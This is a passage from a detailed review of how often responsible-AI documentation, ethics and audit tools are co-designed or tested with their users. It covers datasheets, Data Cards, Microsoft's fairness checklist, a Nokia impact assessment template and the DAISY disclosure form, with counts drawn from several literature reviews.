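Some makers of the tools in the 30 publications that don't mention consulting anyone probably did show their tools to future users, but it is unknown how many. Computer science papers have page limits and seldom include conversations with colleagues about a draft. The 51 tools also include a data documentation template from Microsoft, and a company that issues a form has no particular reason to publish how it drafted it.

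Whether a tool's makers have consulted users can also change from one version to the next. When the first paper on data statements appeared in 2018, only the format's makers had tried it. The workshop took place in 2020, and the article about it appeared in 2024. McMillan-Major and colleagues see a wider pattern, in which several research groups published a first version between 2017 and 2019 and revised it after hearing from users. Of the 51 tools, 31 date from 2022 to 2024, so some may have been too new to have a second version when the reviewers searched. Consulting users late has a drawback, because by then other people may have adopted the first version or built their own tools on it.

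The count of ten tools with stakeholder involvement can also overstate consultation during design, because the caption covers testing as well. A maker who finishes a form, watches four engineers complete it and publishes it unchanged could count as having involved stakeholders. Unreported consultation is probably more common than such testing-only cases, since it is easy to leave a conversation out of a paper, but nobody has measured either.

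The count also covers only tools found in academic databases or on the open web, so it leaves out companies' unpublished internal forms. Inside a company, the maker and the producers share an employer, which makes it easier both to consult producers and to impose a form on them without asking. The search phrases were in English, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the work they found reflects a Western approach to data. The sample includes nothing after March 2025, when they finalised it. They studied only dataset documentation, so their percentages don't apply to model cards, impact assessment forms or audit tools.

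### Who makes the tools, and for whom

Of the 59 publications, 46 have at least one academic author and 31 have only academic authors. Researchers in industry contributed to 27, people in government to seven and people at non-profit organisations to six. Across all 59, 51 percent of the authors work in academia and 39 percent in industry. These figures include the eight studies of documentation in practice, so the proportions for the tools alone may differ slightly.

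Where the makers work affects whom they can easily reach. The Data Cards team worked at Google and could work with the company's dataset teams for two years. The January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" had seven authors, of whom five worked at Microsoft or Google and the other two had been at Microsoft during much of the research. University researchers have to find dataset producers outside their own institutions. The data statements team did this by holding its workshop alongside a language technology conference, which brought in people from Argentina, Mauritius and Sri Lanka but also meant nearly everyone had similar academic training.

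The makers of 46 of the 51 tools named dataset creators as an audience, but only 14 named dataset users and three named dataset auditors. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues encountered the terms "data scientists", "data practitioners", "data creators" and "dataset creators", mostly without definitions or any indication of the stage at which these people work. A "data practitioner" could be the engineer who assembles interview recordings or a colleague who downloads them two years later and finds that one accent is missing. These two people need different things from a datasheet, and a maker who hasn't decided which of them to serve will have trouble deciding whom to consult.

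Pushkarna and colleagues found that dataset teams at Google tended to imagine a single kind of reader, with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar data, but few actual readers fit that description. They therefore separated producers from readers who make decisions about a dataset, including reviewers who never handle the data. They put people who only use the finished product in a third group and recommended a different kind of document for them. This deliberately left the public out of the intended audience, which is at least clearer than a vague promise to serve all stakeholders.

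The review's list of audiences has no category for regulators, members of the public or people affected by a system. The reviewers probably left out some of these groups when they coded each tool's audiences. The datasheets entry lists only dataset creators and dataset users, although Gebru and colleagues also hoped to help policy makers and affected communities. The STANDING Together entry lists dataset creators, data experts and dataset researchers. Yet Alderman and colleagues report that, across the three online rounds of that Delphi study, members of the public made up an average of 15.6 percent of participants, and experts in policy, regulation or law made up 7.5 percent.

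Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues give users, consumers and regulatory institutions as examples of stakeholders, but neither the main text nor the appendix breaks down the count at each stage by type of stakeholder. A maker who interviewed three engineers and a maker who interviewed three regulators would end up in the same row. The count therefore doesn't show how often tool makers consult regulators or affected people. Finding out would require checking who took part for each of the ten tools with reported involvement. The reviewers name only two examples when they discuss those ten, and one is a field study of IBM's FactSheets, which their table classes as a study and leaves out of the 51.

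## How often model documentation, ethics toolkits and audit tools are designed or tested with users

For model cards, ethics toolkits and audit tools, reviewers have mostly counted how many have been tested and recorded whom each is for. They have not counted how many makers involved users in the design, as reviewers did for dataset documentation tools, where ten of 51 had reported stakeholder involvement.

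Involving users in design is easy to confuse with testing a tool on them, because both bring users into contact with the tool maker. Suppose a firm drafts a model card template for hiring models with six recruiters, then publishes it without watching anyone use it. The recruiters influenced the contents, but the firm has no evidence that an engineer can answer the template's questions. A competitor writes its template alone, then gives six recruiters a completed card to read. It learns which parts they misunderstand, although they had no say in what the card covers. A maker who tests one version with users and revises the next based on the results has done some of both.

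### Thirty-seven documentation frameworks

Winecoff and Bogen collected 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and recorded what kind of evaluation came with each. Some makers ran a lab study, which observed practitioners in a controlled research setting, or a real-world study, which observed them at their own work. Others only did a feasibility test. The totals are as follows.

| What the framework documents | Frameworks | Study with practitioners | Feasibility test only | No evaluation |
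|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Models | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Data and models | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole systems | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Methods, tasks or processes | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 37 | 7 | 26 | 4 |

Seven of the 37 frameworks (19 percent) had a study with practitioners. All of these were lab studies except the one for Google's Data Cards. Winecoff and Bogen's text says eight frameworks had empirical evidence, and their total of 22 empirical studies includes those eight plus 14 separate papers, but their list identifies only seven. Counting eight would raise the share only to 22 percent.

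None of the 16 frameworks for whole systems or for methods was studied with practitioners. They include FactSheets and other formats for describing a complete product, which is what a buyer or regulator usually has to judge. The original model card had only a feasibility test. Two model frameworks did have a practitioner study, including the Model Authoring Toolkit, which Shen and colleagues studied with Wikipedia communities. According to Winecoff and Bogen, the study found that treating documentation as a shared exercise led to better-informed decisions about a system's design and deployment.

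The figure of seven combines studies that tested tools with users and studies that involved users in design. It includes the data statements workshop and the Healthsheet interviews, which the makers used to revise their formats, so neither study shows how well the revised version works. Winecoff and Bogen also left out studies whose makers only briefly mentioned consulting people, so the count doesn't distinguish those makers from ones who consulted nobody. For example, they list "Datasheets for Datasets" as a feasibility test, although Gebru and colleagues changed their questions after working with product teams.

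A framework proposed without a practitioner study may have been the subject of one later. Winecoff and Bogen found 14 papers that evaluate documentation without proposing a new format, and 11 of these studied practitioners. The other three examined published documents, such as model cards on Hugging Face. In a lab study by Boyd (2021), practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups had trouble deciding what to do about the concerns, a problem that designers would probably not discover by asking people which questions belong on a form.

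Winecoff and Bogen's review covers 51 publications (37 frameworks and 14 evaluations). The 51 dataset tools reviewed by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues are a separate list, though the two share several entries, including datasheets and Data Cards. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance to governance instead of trying to find every framework, and left out fairness checklists and software that automates documentation. Their percentages describe a well-known group of proposals and may not hold for documentation frameworks in general.

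### A larger count with a looser standard

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for "responsible AI", a broad label for work to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. They drew the tools from a search that returned 1,313 papers and from five earlier reviews, and kept those with concrete instructions and a recognisable user or stage of development. They found evidence that the makers of 82 tools (36.3 percent) had checked usability or effectiveness. They report 151 tools without such evidence, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches their figure of 63.7 percent.

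Kuehnert and colleagues accepted hypothetical case studies and tests of a tool's code as well as real-world pilots, so a tool could qualify as validated without any user taking part. The 36 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of tools whose makers reported testing them with users. By a similarly loose standard, 33 of the 37 documentation frameworks would pass, because they had at least a feasibility test. The large gap probably comes from the mix of tools, since research papers that propose a documentation format usually include a worked example, whereas a company or government department can publish a guide without one.

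Reviewers also classify individual tools differently. Kuehnert and colleagues cite "Datasheets for Datasets" as an example of validation by a real-world pilot, while Winecoff and Bogen class the same article as a feasibility test. Each label fits part of what Gebru and colleagues did, and readers cannot tell from the percentages alone which of these activities a reviewer counted.

Of the 82 validated tools, 78 percent address developers and only 11 percent address end users. Kuehnert and colleagues define end users as people who use a model's output for an organisation's purposes, such as a recruiter reading interview scores. The job applicant would belong to the "impacted communities". About eight of the validated tools (9.8 percent) address these communities, but people from them did not necessarily test the tools. Model cards are among the eight on the basis of two hypothetical case studies.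 Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research finding that the cards' emphasis on accuracy measures can lead people to overlook other harms that may matter more to affected communities.

Some tools with no reported validation involved users in other ways. Kuehnert and colleagues cite the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, a civil rights organisation, which involved consultation or collaboration with relevant groups. They suggest that makers who have developed a tool carefully may not see a need to validate it. They looked only at evidence in each tool's own documentation and excluded tools for governments and policy makers, so their count leaves out later tests by other researchers and forms that regulators use.

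### What a test usually involves

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) looked more closely at how tools are tested. It began with 243 tools and excluded 98, some because they were abstract principles or single mathematical techniques. From the remaining 145, it selected 27 that varied in type, origin and stage of development, then analysed 37 publications about them. Of the 27 tools, fifteen came from industry; ten were software toolkits, six were transparency documents and five were workshop guides.

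In Berman and colleagues' list of activities, 15 of 37 publications involved participants in a workshop, interview, survey or similar exercise. The text of their paper mentions interviews in three more, for a total of 18, or about half. Workshops were the most common activity, reported in nine publications. Seven publications used a worked example, four an illustrative case study, and three the makers' own experience of using the tool. One tool can have several publications, so these counts do not give the share of tools that makers tested with people.

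Most of these tests examined usability, meaning how easily particular people can use a tool. Berman and colleagues distinguish this from effectiveness, meaning whether the tool causes the change its makers want. For the hiring model, a usability test might show that a data scientist can complete the model card in an hour. An effectiveness study would have to show that the card changes something, for example that employers stop using the model for groups on which it performs badly. Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly.

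Evaluators often recruited the people they could reach most easily, and many used their own networks. In four publications, all the participants came from the large technology company where the evaluators worked. Four publications, including one of these, relied mainly on computer science students. Evaluators tended to describe participants by job title, training or technical experience, and only one publication reported their demographic background. Berman and colleagues' tallies do not separate engineers from regulators or affected people, but these recruitment methods favour producers.

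The tasks were also simpler than the work they represented. People usually develop AI in teams, but participants typically used a tool alone, often on a public dataset such as the German credit records or American census data. A data scientist may find a model card easy to complete in a test session but fail to persuade her manager to give her time for it at work. In one evaluation that tried to include teamwork, participants acted as the decision-maker for a team and reviewed an imaginary colleague's analysis notebook. This made the study manageable but left out the disagreements that real colleagues might have.

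Good usability results can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many makers want their tools to fit easily into existing work, but some of these tools are also meant to make engineers stop and reconsider how they work. Berman and colleagues describe a study that compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The automated tool saved time, but its users might understand less because they explored less. Testing only for speed and convenience would favor the automated tool.

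Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety, so the proportions are not estimates for all responsible AI tools. They also could not include companies' unpublished tests. All three worked for an industry research institution. They acknowledge that toolmakers have limited money and limited access to practitioners, but still argue for borrowing methods from medicine and education, where researchers compare people who receive an intervention with similar people who don't. Such a comparison would be hard to run for a toolkit whose software changes every few months, though education researchers face a similar problem because schools change during their studies.

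### Whom ethics toolkits are for

Ethics toolkits are collections of resources for dealing with the social effects of AI, and may include code, checklists, discussion cards or workshop instructions. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied what these toolkits assume about their users. They searched in mid-2021, partly by Googling phrases a practitioner might use, and found 57 candidates. They selected 27 for close reading, favouring variety and requiring some sign that practitioners used the toolkit. Technology companies had made 16 of the 27.

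Six toolkits were for developers, six for data scientists, five for designers, three for policy makers or government leaders, three for advocates, and one each for community groups, civil society organisations and users. A toolkit could have several audiences. A toolkit for a technical audience may still affect everyone else, since the engineer who uses it decides what kinds of error to look for and whose complaints to seek out.

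Many toolkits urge their users to involve people outside the company but give little guidance on how to do it. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit, for example, lists indirect stakeholders and marginalised populations among those to consider, but Wong and colleagues found that it does not explain how to identify specific people or work with them. Microsoft's Community Jury advises a team to bring in a "neutral user researcher" without defining "neutral". The Ethics & Algorithms toolkit, for governments that buy or use AI, recommends engaging communities on equal terms and taking account of power, but offers no method for either. In most toolkits, outsiders supply information to the AI team or receive it, and have no power to change the system.

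The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is an exception, because its users are citizens and community groups. It gives them questions to ask policy makers and technology vendors about an automated system. If a city council bought the interview-scoring model, an applicants' group could use these questions without having to read error rates or run code. Google describes model cards as being for "experts and non-experts alike", which is too broad to identify a particular group that a maker would need to consult.

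Wong and colleagues did not record whether practitioners or communities helped design any of the 27 toolkits. Their findings concern the advice toolkits give about involving people in AI projects, which could be poor even if a toolkit's makers had consulted many communities. By coincidence, Berman and colleagues also studied 27 items. The two studies are related, though, because Madaio worked on both and Berman and colleagues used the earlier study to help find tools. Their agreement about the focus on technical staff is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from two separate searches.

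### Where auditors lack tools

Ojewale and colleagues had collected 390 audit tools by September 2023. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who conduct audits or build tools for them. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms, and the researchers found them largely through professional contacts in North America and Europe. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports over 400 tools and the same 35 interviewees, but gives no breakdown by stage.

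Ojewale and colleagues sorted the 390 tools by audit stage. They counted 184 for standards, 116 for performance analysis, 43 for discovering harms, 42 for collecting data independently, 13 for advocacy after an audit, 12 for gaining access to data or models through the companies that hold them, and two for communicating an audit's results. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher numbers for most stages, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis. Both sets add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. In both, tools for measuring a model far outnumber those for gaining access to it or getting anyone to act on the findings. The 2025 abstract also describes harms discovery, audit communication and advocacy as neglected.

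Auditors most often mentioned difficulty getting data. Some platforms had shut off access or raised its price, and auditors might have to reveal the aim of a study before a company would give them access. One interviewee wanted a compulsory "inspectability API", a standard interface through which researchers could test an online platform with different user profiles and locations. Another wanted a public archive of relevant data. Journalists and other external auditors currently write their own programs to collect data from websites, which break whenever a site changes.

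Auditors were also dissatisfied with standards tools, although many exist. Some found them too vague to apply, while others said they focused on fairness and neglected issues such as privacy and explainability. Several wanted clearer guidance from regulators. An interviewee at a large technology company suggested that this guidance set out what a company must do (the legal minimum), should do (more precise routes to compliance) and could do (best practice for the most ambitious).

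Auditors also wanted help finding and working with affected people. Databases of AI incidents mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports. Interviewees thought affected people could point out harms an auditor would miss, but warned against involving them only for appearances and said they should be paid fairly. Among the standards tools, Ojewale and colleagues found 75 principle statements and similar documents, but only six methods for setting standards with affected groups.

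This mismatch is indirect evidence that toolmakers have not asked auditors what they need. But even if they interviewed every auditor, they could not force a platform to open its data. Auditors also often adapt existing tools or build their own. A journalist who writes a program to collect applicants' scores can design it for her own needs without consulting other users, although another newsroom might struggle to use it.

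Ojewale and colleagues labelled each tool by licence, type of organisation, audit target, format and whether it was for internal or external auditors, but did not measure user involvement in design. Their only comment on the subject gives no figures. They write that Microsoft designed its AI Fairness Checklist with practitioners, but that many other standards frameworks "did not obviously consult practitioners" and even fewer involved affected people. Kuehnert and colleagues later cite this as a statement about many AI auditing tools, but it covers only standards frameworks, not software such as Fairlearn.

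Some newer audit projects report working with users. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026) describe designing audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching and AI systems may misrepresent both. Deng, Claire and colleagues (2025) studied WeAudit with end users and industry practitioners. WeAudit helps ordinary users compare the outputs of generative AI and report harms. Both projects appeared after Ojewale and colleagues finished collecting the 390 tools, and researchers have not yet measured how common such work has become.

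### The counts side by side

| Review | What the reviewers counted | Out of | Result | What the count cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winecoff and Bogen | Frameworks with a practitioner study | 37 documentation frameworks | 7 in the list, 8 in the text | How many makers consulted users but mentioned it only briefly |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Tools with any reported validation | 226 responsible AI tools | 82 | How many makers tested their tools with users |
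| Berman and colleagues | Publications that discuss effectiveness directly | 37 publications on 27 tools | 4 | How common such testing is across all tools |
| Wong and colleagues | Intended audiences | 27 ethics toolkits | 6 for developers, 1 for community groups | Whether any audience helped with the design |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Tools for each stage of an audit | 390 audit tools | 184 for standards, 2 for communicating results | Whether users helped to design or test any of them |

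## Tools designed with the practitioners who fill them in

Ojewale and colleagues name Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist as an example of a tool designed with practitioners. Its makers published a detailed account of the design process, as did the makers of three other tools: Google's Data Cards, a template for impact assessment reports from Nokia Bell Labs, and DAISY, a form for researchers to disclose how they used AI in a paper. The people who fill in these tools influenced the design of all four, but there is less evidence that their involvement improved the documentation. Only Google's teams used their tool in real work during its design. Only one trial compared a co-designed form with a more conventional one, and its participants read finished reports instead of writing them.

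### A fairness checklist and the fear of box-ticking

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a checklist for finding and reducing the harm AI systems do by treating people unfairly. Fifteen were product or programme managers, 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the rest included designers, software engineers and consultants. The researchers were wary of checklists because airline pilots had skipped items on pre-flight checklists or run several together, with catastrophic results, and surgeons had at first refused to use surgical ones.

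The researchers began by interviewing 14 people about how their teams handled fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. They showed interviewees a surgical checklist as an example, but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues at Microsoft drafted a fairness checklist from existing ones and earlier research, so the practitioners did not write the first version. In two rounds of 90-minute workshops, 38 people then went through the draft item by item. They put coloured dots on items their teams would find especially easy or hard, and sticky notes where they wanted an item reworded, added or removed. The researchers revised the draft after each round. In the second round, they also showed participants storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly, and asked them to draw their own.

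Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, but several feared that teams would tick the boxes and stop thinking. One data scientist recalled people who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their software was safe. A product manager warned that any item based on whether a team had met a certain number of things would be easy to game. Another data scientist said that product managers had an incentive to look as if they had done the right thing.

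In the finished version of Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, teams must "define fairness criteria" of their own and "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms. It has no pass marks or yes-or-no questions. A data scientist working on the hiring model would have to list the groups it might affect, consider several types of harm to each, and decide which expected benefits she would give up to prevent those harms, whereas she could tick a yes-or-no question such as "Have you tested for bias?" after a single test. An introductory note warns that completing the items "will not guarantee fairness".

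It is hard to tell how much of this came from the workshops. According to Madaio and colleagues, the first draft already contained the words "scrutinize" and "define fairness criteria" and followed six stages of a system's life, from envisioning it to revising it after launch. Early interviews may have shaped these choices, or the researchers may have made them unprompted, since they also criticise the yes-or-no format of earlier checklists. The items did become more detailed. One item in the first draft, "Envision system purpose and scrutinize for potential fairness issues", became three steps in the published version, with prompts about who would gain or lose power and whether the system should exist.

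Practitioners had more influence on the suggested times for using the checklist. Research on surgical checklists had found that people use them more when the items fall at natural pauses in the work. The researchers asked participants when their teams already paused, then added examples of these pauses to each stage, such as product greenlighting meetings for the first and code reviews for later ones.

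The researchers also kept some checklist items that practitioners considered unrealistic. Most participants thought it would be difficult to gather views from diverse stakeholders because they lacked the resources or methods, and several said the same about monitoring fairness after launch. Removing everything practitioners found hard would have cut the items most likely to give a job applicant a say.

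### The checklist four years later

The 2020 study ended with plans for pilots. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed it up in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by interviewing 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had already used the checklist. The researchers asked the practitioners to adapt the checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud, and to sketch how their teams would do this.

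The six-stage order did not suit everyone. A product manager who had used the checklist wanted to know whether they could skip irrelevant stages, and a policy adviser would have grouped the items by theme instead. The adviser loved the prompt about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone would have to turn each item into a task, assign it and set a deadline, but the checklist's makers had not specified who. Participants mostly expected product managers to do this, with help from data scientists.

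They were less sure who should judge whether an item was complete, or who could stop a launch. If the hiring model made more errors for older applicants, the data scientist could record this and still not know who should decide whether to launch it. The product manager wanted a trained adviser with enough authority to approve the work. But despite the careful wording, a manager who had used a different ethics checklist still worried that people would "just do it as busywork" if a compliance officer imposed one on every project.

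Participants also thought that adapting the checklist as a team would make colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a shared vocabulary. All of these views came from what participants remembered or imagined, since ten of the 13 had never used this checklist and the researchers did not watch anyone use it at work.

### Data Cards in daily use

Google's Data Cards provide better evidence about daily use. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams, which produced 22 cards for datasets of images, text, video and other material. The researchers could therefore see how the teams used a template as well as what they said about it.

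The researchers showed early drafts to nine people from outside the company with backgrounds in fields such as policy, law and design research, who wrote comments on printed cards. The researchers turned these comments into advice for the teams. Participants across the project's studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque and full of dense technical language. The researchers then combined recurring questions into a standard template covering 31 themes, and surveyed employees to learn how each theme's importance varied with a person's job and the type of data. The 30 internal experts who took part in a three-day study could easily name examples of poor documentation but no exemplary ones.

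After working with producers, the researchers made the template more structured by adding multiple-choice answers, suggested formats and examples, which producers found useful as a guide to how much detail to give. Producers also frequently asked for automation, but readers objected strongly to automating fields that explain assumptions or reasons. The researchers recommend automating only where it makes an answer more accurate and leaving explanations to people.

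Despite this collaboration, producers worked around the template. Many copied a finished card for a similar dataset and edited it, which was quicker but carried over answers that were wrong for the new dataset. They also reworded questions and deleted sections that seemed irrelevant. When they were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A", so readers couldn't tell whether the question didn't apply or the answer was unknown. Altered copies took a lot of work to update when a new version of the template came out.

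The researchers responded by changing how colleagues reviewed the cards. At first they had assigned two reviewers to each card, but the comments were speculative and hard to act on. Working with experts at the company, they collected more than 98 concepts that people use to judge datasets and documentation, and reduced them to five headings: accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risks. Reviewers then rated a card from "Poor" to "Outstanding" under each heading, gave evidence for the rating and suggested a next step. The reviewers found it easier to give specific advice this way.

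In two cases, writing a card also affected work on the data. One team had labelled people in 30,000 images by perceived age and gender, and its card showed that nearly 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. The producers traced the problem to very small images of people and added a section to explain it. Another team spent about 20 hours documenting a set of biographies for translation research. Writing the card led the team to reconsider how it had selected the data and defined gender. This lengthened the project, but the researchers thought it improved the dataset.

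These accounts come from the tool's makers, who also helped write both cards. Some employees started making cards without being required to, which suggests that they saw some value in them. Pushkarna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of that value.

### An impact assessment template made with compliance experts

Likely readers helped design the Nokia Bell Labs template from the start. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) first asked two compliance experts to help sort extracts from the European Union's AI Act, a US government framework for managing AI risk and an international standard for AI management. The resulting topics became the first version. Fourteen AI practitioners and six more compliance experts then reviewed successive versions in four batches. Each person received the current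 draft and summaries of the three frameworks in advance, then discussed the draft for 30 minutes. The researchers revised the template between batches and stopped at the fifth version, when they were hearing nothing significantly new.

The first participants came from a mailing list at one large technology company and were asked to suggest others. Most of the practitioners were researchers, so the group may have been more comfortable with long technical documents than an ordinary product team.

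The practitioners' comments most clearly affected the section on risks. The frameworks refer to risks to individuals, groups, organisations and society, and practitioners had trouble imagining realistic examples for each. The researchers therefore grouped risks by where they come from: the system's technical capabilities, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects on society, the economy and the environment. An engineer can start with what she knows about the model, but the change may be less helpful to a reader acting on behalf of job applicants, because the risks to applicants could now be spread over three lists.

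The sessions also produced general requirements that the template suit many kinds of system and that people in different roles be able to follow it. The final version has five sections, covering the system's use, its risks, ways to reduce them, its benefits and its governance. Teams can rearrange or omit sections.

The researchers tested the template on an app that supports people in meetings. A researcher and a designer from the app's team responded to 32 statements about it, and two of the template's makers sorted the responses into the template. The two compliance experts from the first stage checked the report and found no inconsistencies. Nobody from the app's team filled in the template itself, so the trial provides little evidence of how long that would take or which parts a busy producer would leave blank.

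Thirteen new participants (eight practitioners from the company and five compliance experts) then read this report and a generic one about the same app. The generic report followed the usual structure of existing impact assessments, with sections on intended use, risks and mitigation. Participants spent up to 15 minutes on each report, in alternating order, and rated both on a five-point scale. On average, they judged the co-designed version more complete under all three frameworks, though its rating was lowest for the AI Act. They also thought it covered the system and its effects more broadly. Both versions scored well for adaptability to different uses and roles.

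Of the four tools' trials, this one comes closest to comparing a co-designed form with one made without users, but it does not isolate the effect of co-design. The researchers put together the generic version themselves, with mostly the same content, but left out the list of benefits, which gave the co-designed report an advantage on breadth. The co-designed template also drew on three regulatory frameworks, so it might have been rated as more complete even without the 20 reviewers' input. The ratings are opinions about one report, and nobody used either version to make a decision.

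### DAISY: disclosing the use of AI in research

Many publishers require authors to disclose substantial use of AI, but give little guidance on what to write. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) checked 100 recent papers and found only two disclosure statements, one of which reported that the authors had used no AI. Their tool is an online form that generates a disclosure statement from an author's answers. Constantinides also worked on the Nokia template, and the DAISY researchers adapted their method from related work by the group behind that template, so the two projects are not fully independent.

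Eleven academics took part in four one-hour design sessions. Some also had experience as reviewers, editors or conference chairs, but eight had never written a disclosure statement. They first saw a summary of publishers' policies and suggested what a tool should do. The researchers then showed them a list of requirements drawn from policies and earlier studies, which they could accept or dispute. Each person finished by sketching a tool. They had more freedom to propose something different than participants in the fairness workshops, who started from a full draft.

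Participants disagreed about what they wanted. Most, especially those outside the field of human–computer interaction, drew simple forms to use when submitting a paper. One said that disclosure "should not be another obstacle". Several specialists in that field proposed more ambitious systems, including logs that would record AI use as it happened. The researchers chose the simple form. They also dropped the features they had originally listed for co-authors and for reusing a statement with another publisher, because few participants considered them a priority.

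In DAISY, an author rates how much AI helped with six activities, including coding, drafting and language editing, and can add details. For the trial, 31 academics who had not taken part in the design each chose a paper they had helped to write. They wrote a disclosure statement for it unaided, then used DAISY to generate another, then edited the generated one. The study's lead author checked each statement for six elements that publishers' policies call for.

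| Element | Written unaided | Generated by DAISY | Generated, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Where in the paper the author used it | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Author's responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| Average number of elements, out of 6 | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |

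The average statement also grew from 260 characters to 388. Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the large improvement in completeness is unsurprising, because the form has fields for the information being scored. Still, a written explanation alone was not enough. Participants had first read a definition of a disclosure statement that mentioned every element except the extent of use, yet most left out the version, the location and their own responsibility.

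Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the gain could come from practice. The study also compared using the form with using no form, so a form with the same fields, designed by the researchers alone, might have done as well. Nobody checked the statements against records of what their authors had done, so a complete statement could still be false.

Authors found the task easy, rating it 8.76 out of 10 on average. Their comfort with submitting the statement rose from 6.68 for the unaided version to 7.16 for the generated one and 8.00 for the edited one, but these differences could be due to chance. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine the unaided one and seven the unedited generated one. One author realised while filling in the form that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers might count as AI assistance. Others disliked the prose. "It sounds like a robot," one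 wrote, and another worried that reviewers would read too much into a word like "few". No author submitted the statements to a journal as part of the study.

### What producers changed, and what they could not

Producers differed on whether they wanted ready-made answers. Those who discussed the fairness checklist objected to questions that a team could answer with a tick, whereas those who wrote Data Cards welcomed ready-made choices, and one DAISY user wanted more of them. This may be because the tasks differ. Listing the tools used for a paper is mostly factual, but deciding whether a hiring model is fair takes judgement, and ready-made answers could cut the discussion short.

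The order of each form tends to follow the producers' own work: stages of development in the checklist, sources of risk in the Nokia template and research activities in DAISY. Co-design had less effect on length. An earlier version of the fairness checklist had six to fourteen items in each stage, and the published version has five to eleven steps in each, by a rough count. DAISY has six categories of activity, compared with fourteen in an earlier framework its makers drew on, but statements written with it are longer than those authors wrote unaided.

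Practitioners in several projects cared about how a tool fits into their existing work. The policy adviser in the 2024 checklist study suggested adding fairness to existing privacy reviews, because colleagues were tired of reviews. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes cards that help designers think about values and harms. The researchers first put the cards on a separate website, where 30 designers valued the content but disliked having to leave their usual software. The researchers then rebuilt the toolkit inside FigJam, a shared whiteboard program, and tried it with 12 designers.

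How the tools assign responsibility changed less, and none of the provisions described here gives a data scientist the power to delay a release. The fairness checklist includes a step for referring certain harms to leadership. Teams that cannot fix a problem are to document why and "consider aborting development", but the checklist has no line for an approver's signature. The Nokia template has a section for naming who is responsible for governing the system's use. DAISY's generated statements typically affirm that authors are responsible for their papers, which was already the publishers' position.

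Co-design also did not give producers more time or change what their employers paid them to do. "I get paid to go fast," one software engineer told the researchers in 2020, and others feared that raising fairness problems would harm their careers. Some participants wanted companies to consider fairness when evaluating managers. Checklist designers can record such requests, but only company leaders can grant them. Another participant said a chief technology officer's remark about ethics "was magic" because someone with authority had finally asked for the work.

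Most of the evidence from these projects therefore concerns better drafts, or people's opinions of them. To measure the effect of co-design, researchers would need to give similar teams two forms that cover the same topics, one designed with producers and one without, then compare how accurately the teams filled them in and whether readers acted on the answers. Such experiments are rare in the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies involving industry practitioners and found only two that used controlled experiments and three that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people about their work as they do it. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who helped make the fairness checklist, also worked on the review. The review also found that companies were adopting responsible AI tools more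 widely, but that practitioners still often lacked training, organisational support and tools that suited their daily work.

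## Tools designed with regulators, patients and the public

Engineers mostly want a form they can fill in quickly and correctly. The lawyers, regulators and campaigners who read the result want to know whom a system could harm and what anyone can do about it. Some tool makers have involved these outside readers in the design, and a few have worked with patients, members of the public or ordinary users of AI. These people have mainly influenced which facts a tool covers, and have had much less influence over whether companies and public bodies use it.

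### What outside readers say they lack

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on AI policy or advocacy from outside the technology industry. Thirteen belonged to civil society organisations and six were attorneys with experience of AI regulation. Sixteen of the 19 were based in the United States.

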